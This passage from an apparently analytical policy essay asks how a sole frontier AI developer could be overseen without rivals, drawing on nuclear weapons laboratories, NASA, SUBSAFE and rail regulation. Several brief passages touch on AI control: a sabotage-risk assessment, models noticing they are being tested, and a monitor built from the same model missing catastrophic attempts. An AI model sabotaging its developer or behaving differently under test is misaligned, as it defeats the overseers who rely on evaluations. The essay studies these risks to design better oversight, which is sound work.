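A single Western AI project could be judged in a similar way against Chinese developers. Several of them publish their models' weights, so Western evaluators can test those models more thoroughly than they can test a rival's private ones. However, Chinese models are some months behind, and a weaker model may behave well only because it is less capable of behaving badly. Testing a downloaded model also does not reveal how well its maker protects its most advanced systems, how often staff ignore a warning or how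 many near misses the company has had. Ofwat can demand this kind of information from the companies it regulates, but no Western regulator could demand it from a company in China.

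## Substitutes a single developer could build

A state that wants only one organisation to do something dangerous can still split that organisation in two. The United States has done this with nuclear weapons since 1952. Only the government may have them made, but it pays two laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California, to design the nuclear part of the warhead. A third laboratory, Sandia, designs the electronics, fuses and locks around it.

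### Why the United States founded a second weapons laboratory

Los Alamos designed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. After the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, the physicist Edward Teller complained that Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb and lobbied for a second laboratory to compete with it. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, resisted until the Air Force took his side in late 1951.

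According to *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, scientists do better work when equally skilled people challenge them, and a second group reduces the risk of blind spots. But Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, was set up partly to speed up weapons work, and most supporters of a single AI project want the opposite. The Soviet Union set up its own second weapons laboratory in 1955.

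Livermore's task was to pursue designs deliberately different from those at Los Alamos. Its first three tests failed, and it began to succeed in 1955. The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. Each started from a military requirement, such as a warhead of a certain power that would fit a particular missile. Both laboratories proposed designs, and the team with the better one usually developed it. When a nuclear test went badly, the laboratories shared the results and looked for the flaw together.

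The competitions produced warheads small enough for submarine missiles, along with safety improvements such as a conventional explosive that is much harder to set off by accident. But the laboratories were competing to meet the customer's requirements. The competition for the W88, a submarine warhead of the 1980s, especially emphasized small size. The winning design used the older, more sensitive explosive because the safer one is bulkier and heavier for the same effect. In 1990, a panel of physicists led by Sidney Drell questioned that choice in a report to Congress on weapons safety. Two AI teams competing for the same government's approval would likewise make safer systems only if the government rewarded safety.

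The laboratories rarely reviewed each other's work in this period, and usually did so after a failure. In the best-known case, Livermore had begun to develop and test an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb, and Los Alamos showed that it was infeasible.

### After the tests stopped

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, after 1,032 explosions. Until then a laboratory could discover a serious mistake through a test in Nevada. Since then designers have had to judge ageing warheads from old test data, computer models, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and criticism from colleagues.

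The National Academies estimate that each laboratory now takes part in about 800 reviews a year. About half involve only its own staff, and the others include people from another laboratory or from outside the weapons programme. Since 2003 the law has also required "red teams", drawn from all three laboratories, to challenge the yearly assessment of each warhead.

Los Alamos and Livermore use different computer codes and different models of how plutonium behaves. When their results are similar, both laboratories trust them more, and when the results differ, they look for the reason. In *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition* (House Armed Services Committee, 2016), study co-chair Paul Peercy testified that the two laboratories' models do give different answers, which raises the question of which is right. With only one answer, a single laboratory would have had less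 reason to doubt it.

The laboratories tried several ways of organising independent reviews of their warheads. In 1996 and 1997 two teams each spent years re-examining one submarine warhead, the W76, from its design to its test history. The laboratories found this cumbersome and replaced it with smaller reviews. Since 2008 each director has been able to ask a team at the other laboratory to assess his own warheads independently. The team uses its own models and reports only to the director who asked. Current and former directors said the arrangement works because nobody wins or loses and no funding depends on the result.

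The National Academies concluded that peer review was "healthy and robust". The best examples they gave of its value involve outsiders as well as rivals. A British reviewer who had never worked on weapons systems found a mathematical error that Sandia's own reviewers had missed in a safety signal, and the US Air Force made changes as a result. Someone who knew about nuclear fuel, but not weapons, suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both design laboratories adopted it.

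They also found few reviews that had led to a major change of course. They attributed this partly to the designers' skill and partly to their often catching their own mistakes while preparing for a review. They looked for problems that reviewers had missed and found no clear examples. The lack of examples is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992, and one could have exposed a mistake that both laboratories made.

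The study identified several weaknesses:

- Reviewers from inside a laboratory can be too close to the work to see subtle faults.
- Los Alamos and Livermore had no written rules for most reviews, such as when to hold one or what to do about its findings.
- Staff move between the laboratories, and officials encourage them to share codes, so some observers worry that the two are becoming too alike to check each other.
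- The laboratories had held no full design competition since 1992, and within about a decade nobody with experience of designing and testing a weapon would be left.

An attempt to revive competition between the laboratories in the 2000s, through a study for a new warhead, went badly. Each team criticised the other's design in a large meeting attended by officials who would help choose between them. The criticism improved both designs but caused lasting resentment between the laboratories and distrust of the agency in charge. Congress then cancelled the project before anyone had built a prototype.

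The study's favourable verdict was not entirely independent. The agency that runs the laboratories paid for the study, and the committee members had dealings with the laboratories. The co-chairs also told Congress that some of the outside reviewers had not fully supported the conclusions. But the disagreement they described was mainly about whether designers need to practise on new weapons, and less about whether the laboratories should review each other.

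### What the weapons laboratories had that an AI project may lack

The rival laboratories kept their work secret from the public, but staff at each could obtain the clearances needed to examine the other's work in detail. Competing AI companies seldom allow this. A single AI project could copy the arrangement by having two teams review each other's work. But outsiders would have to trust people with clearances, and would learn little if both teams agreed to play down a problem.

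Both laboratories also depend on a single funder, the government. It has paid for both for more than seventy years, which shows that a state can fund duplication over the long term. But it had particular reasons to do so, since the laboratories bring jobs to two states and the military wanted new weapons. A government in a hurry to build AGI might decide that the first team could make better use of the second team's chips. Hadshar and Davidson warn that teams inside one project might race each other, and a single funder could encourage this by rewarding the faster team.

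The record of tests is the hardest condition to reproduce. The laboratories can check a new model of a warhead against decades of explosions, including many that surprised the designers. Jill Dahlburg, Peercy's co-chair, told Congress that without experiments "you can delude yourself very easily". AI developers can run their systems whenever they like, so for ordinary faults they are better off than the laboratories are now. But they have no past losses of control to check their predictions against, and they face a problem the laboratories don't, because a capable model may notice that it is being tested.

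### NASA's dependent safety staff

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 shows what can happen when an organisation checks itself with people whose budgets depend on the project. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff relied on the shuttle programme for their funding and were mostly passive in the meetings where managers discussed the foam that had hit Columbia's wing. Engineers who wanted pictures of the damage had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

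The board held up three outside programmes as models. All of them worked for the US government:

- **Naval Reactors** oversees the reactors in the Navy's ships and submarines, and requires staff to bring up minority opinions.
- **SUBSAFE** certifies that submarines can resist flooding, and separates the people who run a project from those who set its technical requirements and those who check compliance.
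- **The Aerospace Corporation**, a nonprofit, checks each Air Force launch independently of the companies that build the rocket.

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, and its nuclear propulsion programme, Naval Reactors, are the best evidence that an organisation without a domestic rival can be very safe. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since it founded SUBSAFE, it has lost only the Scorpion, in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Naval Reactors has thousands of reactor-years without a reactor accident. But the Navy created SUBSAFE because the Thresher had sunk in 1963 with 129 people on board, and it could study that loss and keep operating submarines. Submarines also change far more slowly than AI models.

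The board proposed an independent technical authority, paid directly by NASA's headquarters and with no responsibility for schedules or costs. It would be responsible for the technical requirements, and only it could grant exceptions. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, so managers could no longer redefine a warning sign as normal. NASA set up such an authority and reorganised it within about two years.

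The shuttle then flew 22 more times without a loss, but this does not show that the reform worked. Columbia was the second shuttle lost in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row is about two in three.

### Comparing a railway with its neighbours and with itself

Network Rail owns nearly all of Britain's main railway lines, so its regulator, now called the Office of Rail and Road, has no second British network to compare it with. In its 2008 review, the regulator used data on about a dozen European railways and adjusted for differences such as track length and traffic. It concluded that the best of them would maintain and renew a network like Britain's for more than a third less, and it required Network Rail to save about a fifth over five years. Network Rail disputed the size of the gap. Countries keep their accounts differently, and a railway that has just replaced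 its track looks cheap to run for years.

The regulator also compares Network Rail's regions with one another. In 2023 it opened an investigation into the Wales and Western region, where punctuality had been getting worse. The economists John Kennedy and Andrew Smith had earlier compared the network's zones and found that the company could save a good deal of money by applying its own best practice everywhere.

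Comparing regions filters out some of the effects of national conditions, such as a rise in the price of steel. But every region follows the same standards and answers to the same board, so the comparison can show which region performs best but not whether a different company would run them all better. The regulator also mainly compared costs and punctuality, which are easy to measure. An AI regulator could compare a developer's offices or product teams in the same way and learn which one reports faults fastest, but it would learn much less about a training method that all of them use.

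### Two independent teams

A sole AI developer could keep two teams that each train frontier models and examine the other's. MacAskill's project could do this by hiring two companies and keeping them separate. The second team would provide most of what a rival does: a basis for comparison, expert critics, and another place for a worried engineer to work without leaving the field.

Its value depends on how different the teams' mistakes are. Suppose each team misses one dangerous flaw in five. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same flaw 4% of the time. If some flaws lie in a blind spot that both teams share, the second team helps less:

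| Share of each team's misses that come from a shared blind spot | Chance that both miss a flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Half | 11% |
| Nine tenths | 18% |
| All | 20% |

When half of the misses are shared, even a hundred teams would miss at least 10% of flaws. Spending on different methods would then do more good than spending on more teams. The teams would need separate training data, code and staff, and enough computing power to train models of similar ability. All of this costs money, and managers will always be able to show that sharing would be more efficient. The weapons laboratories came under pressure to share their codes in this way.

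The teams also need some protection from their common employer. If the same director sets both budgets and wants an early launch, both teams have a reason to judge a model leniently. The weapons laboratories' experience suggests separating review from competition, so that one team can report a fault in the other's work to that team's director without taking its funding. But a private report does not help the public if the director ignores it, so a separate body would need to see it too.

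### Outside evaluators with deep access

Outside evaluators can provide the independence that an internal team lacks. In October 2025 Anthropic published an assessment of whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic's stress-testing team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, both reviewed the assessment. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. This kind of review is useful because it shows which parts of an assessment hold up under criticism.

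Evaluators need access to unreleased models, internal incident records, and staff who may speak freely. They also need expertise, and most people who have it work for developers. After a merger, nearly all of these experts would work, or have worked, for the same developer.

Someone must also be able to act on what the evaluators find. This is possible even when a whole country depends on one operator. In October 2016, for example, the French nuclear regulator ordered Électricité de France to shut down five reactors ahead of schedule to check the steel in their steam generators, even though reactors supplied most of the country's electricity.

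Boeing shows how the arrangement can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration let some Boeing employees certify parts of the company's aircraft on the government's behalf. These employees had excellent access, but 39% of those surveyed in 2016 said they had felt undue pressure. Evaluators working inside an AI developer would be in a better position if someone else chose and paid them. They could still come to depend on the developer for future access, and if there were only one developer, they could not do this work anywhere else. If they used the developer's own tests, they would also miss whatever those tests miss.

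### Absolute limits on risk

A regulator with no similar developers to compare against could set a fixed limit on risk. The developer could then not lower its standards merely because a rival had. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows for such a change. British safety regulators have treated a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the highest risk an industrial plant may impose on any member of the public. Governments would have to agree on a much stricter limit for frontier AI, because the same risk to everyone alive would mean more than 800,000 expected deaths a year.

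A developer could not show that it met such a limit by waiting for accidents, so it would have to calculate the risk from the probability of each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 1 in 10 chance that a model attempts something catastrophic, a 1 in 50 chance that the monitoring misses it, and a 1 in 20 chance that the last safeguards fail. If these are independent, the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. If the monitor is instead another copy of the same model and misses half of the first model's attempts, the risk rises to 1 in 400 without anyone breaking a rule.

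Something similar happened with nuclear weapons. In 1968 the US Defense Department set a limit of one in a million on the chance that an accident, such as a fire or a plane crash, would cause a nuclear explosion in a warhead. Drell's panel reported in 1990 that new three-dimensional calculations showed a greater risk in some warheads than people had believed. The older estimates came from simpler models, and having two laboratories had not prevented the error.

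The laboratories now express their confidence in a warhead as the ratio Q = M/U, where M is the margin between its expected performance and the minimum at which it works, and U is the uncertainty. A warhead with a margin of 20 units and an uncertainty of 10 has a ratio of 2. If a rival's model shows that the uncertainty is 25, the ratio falls to 0.8 and the laboratories can no longer rely on the margin. The National Academies note that this method depends heavily on expert judgement and therefore on peer review. An absolute limit can replace a comparator as the standard, but someone independent still has to check the numbers.

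### Comparison with earlier models

A sole developer could still compare its current model with its past ones. It can keep an old model and run it again, an advantage over an airline comparing itself with its own past.

In the earlier example of judging firms by their peers, common shocks had a variance of 9 and luck a variance of 1. If conditions change independently from year to year, a regulator who compares this year's incidents with last year's faces noise with a variance of 20, twice that of looking at one year alone, because both years' shocks and luck enter the comparison. But if testers attack the old and new models in the same week with the same new tricks, the shock affects both and cancels. That leaves a variance of 2, the same as in a comparison with one peer.

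Running the same tests on an older and a newer model compares only what testers can rerun, which excludes last year's staff, security and management. The comparison also misses any fault that both models inherited from the same training data. A more capable model may do better on a test because it recognises the test.

Standards can also slip a little at a time. A rule that let each new model fail up to 5% more often than its predecessor would let the tenth successor fail 63% more often than the original. NASA came to accept foam loss in a similar way, because foam had fallen off on earlier flights without destroying a shuttle. The regulator would therefore need to compare every new model with the same old one, and keep that old model where the developer could not alter it.

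### Coordinating several developers instead

The alternative is to keep several developers and coordinate them. In September 2026, talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about a standards body led to a plan to launch one by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Nobody has yet set out how it would enforce these standards.

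The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The working group had not decided whether the body would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The group did not expect the body to cover Meta or most open-source developers at first.

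The companies are modelling the body on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. But brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA by law, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency approves its rules. The planned AI body would have no government backing. INPO, the nuclear industry's own institute, needed a regulator that could close the Peach Bottom plant before the plant's owner took its complaints seriously. The political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic, whose chief executive has called for a slower pace, was winning the race at the time. According to 李, some people in the industry also worry that the planned body could make it hard for some competitors, especially open-source developers, to help set standards.

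Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes putting more of this into law. Its five principles for legislation on frontier AI are compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

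The proposals would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the new law, and would let states adopt stricter rules in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

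As of early December, Amodei calls the five principles an early outline, not a law. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and says it has taken first steps towards following the rest voluntarily. A White House accord on superintelligence has also recommended similar steps to other companies.

Most of Amodei's principles would work with one developer too. A government could require a sole project to assess its risks, admit evaluators and wait between models, and the project would not lose ground to a domestic rival by complying. But a sole project could not reproduce the "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for, in which companies copy each other's good practices. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. His evidence is his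 own experience of hiring, and a company can copy a practice for show, but this pressure exists only if recruits can choose between companies.
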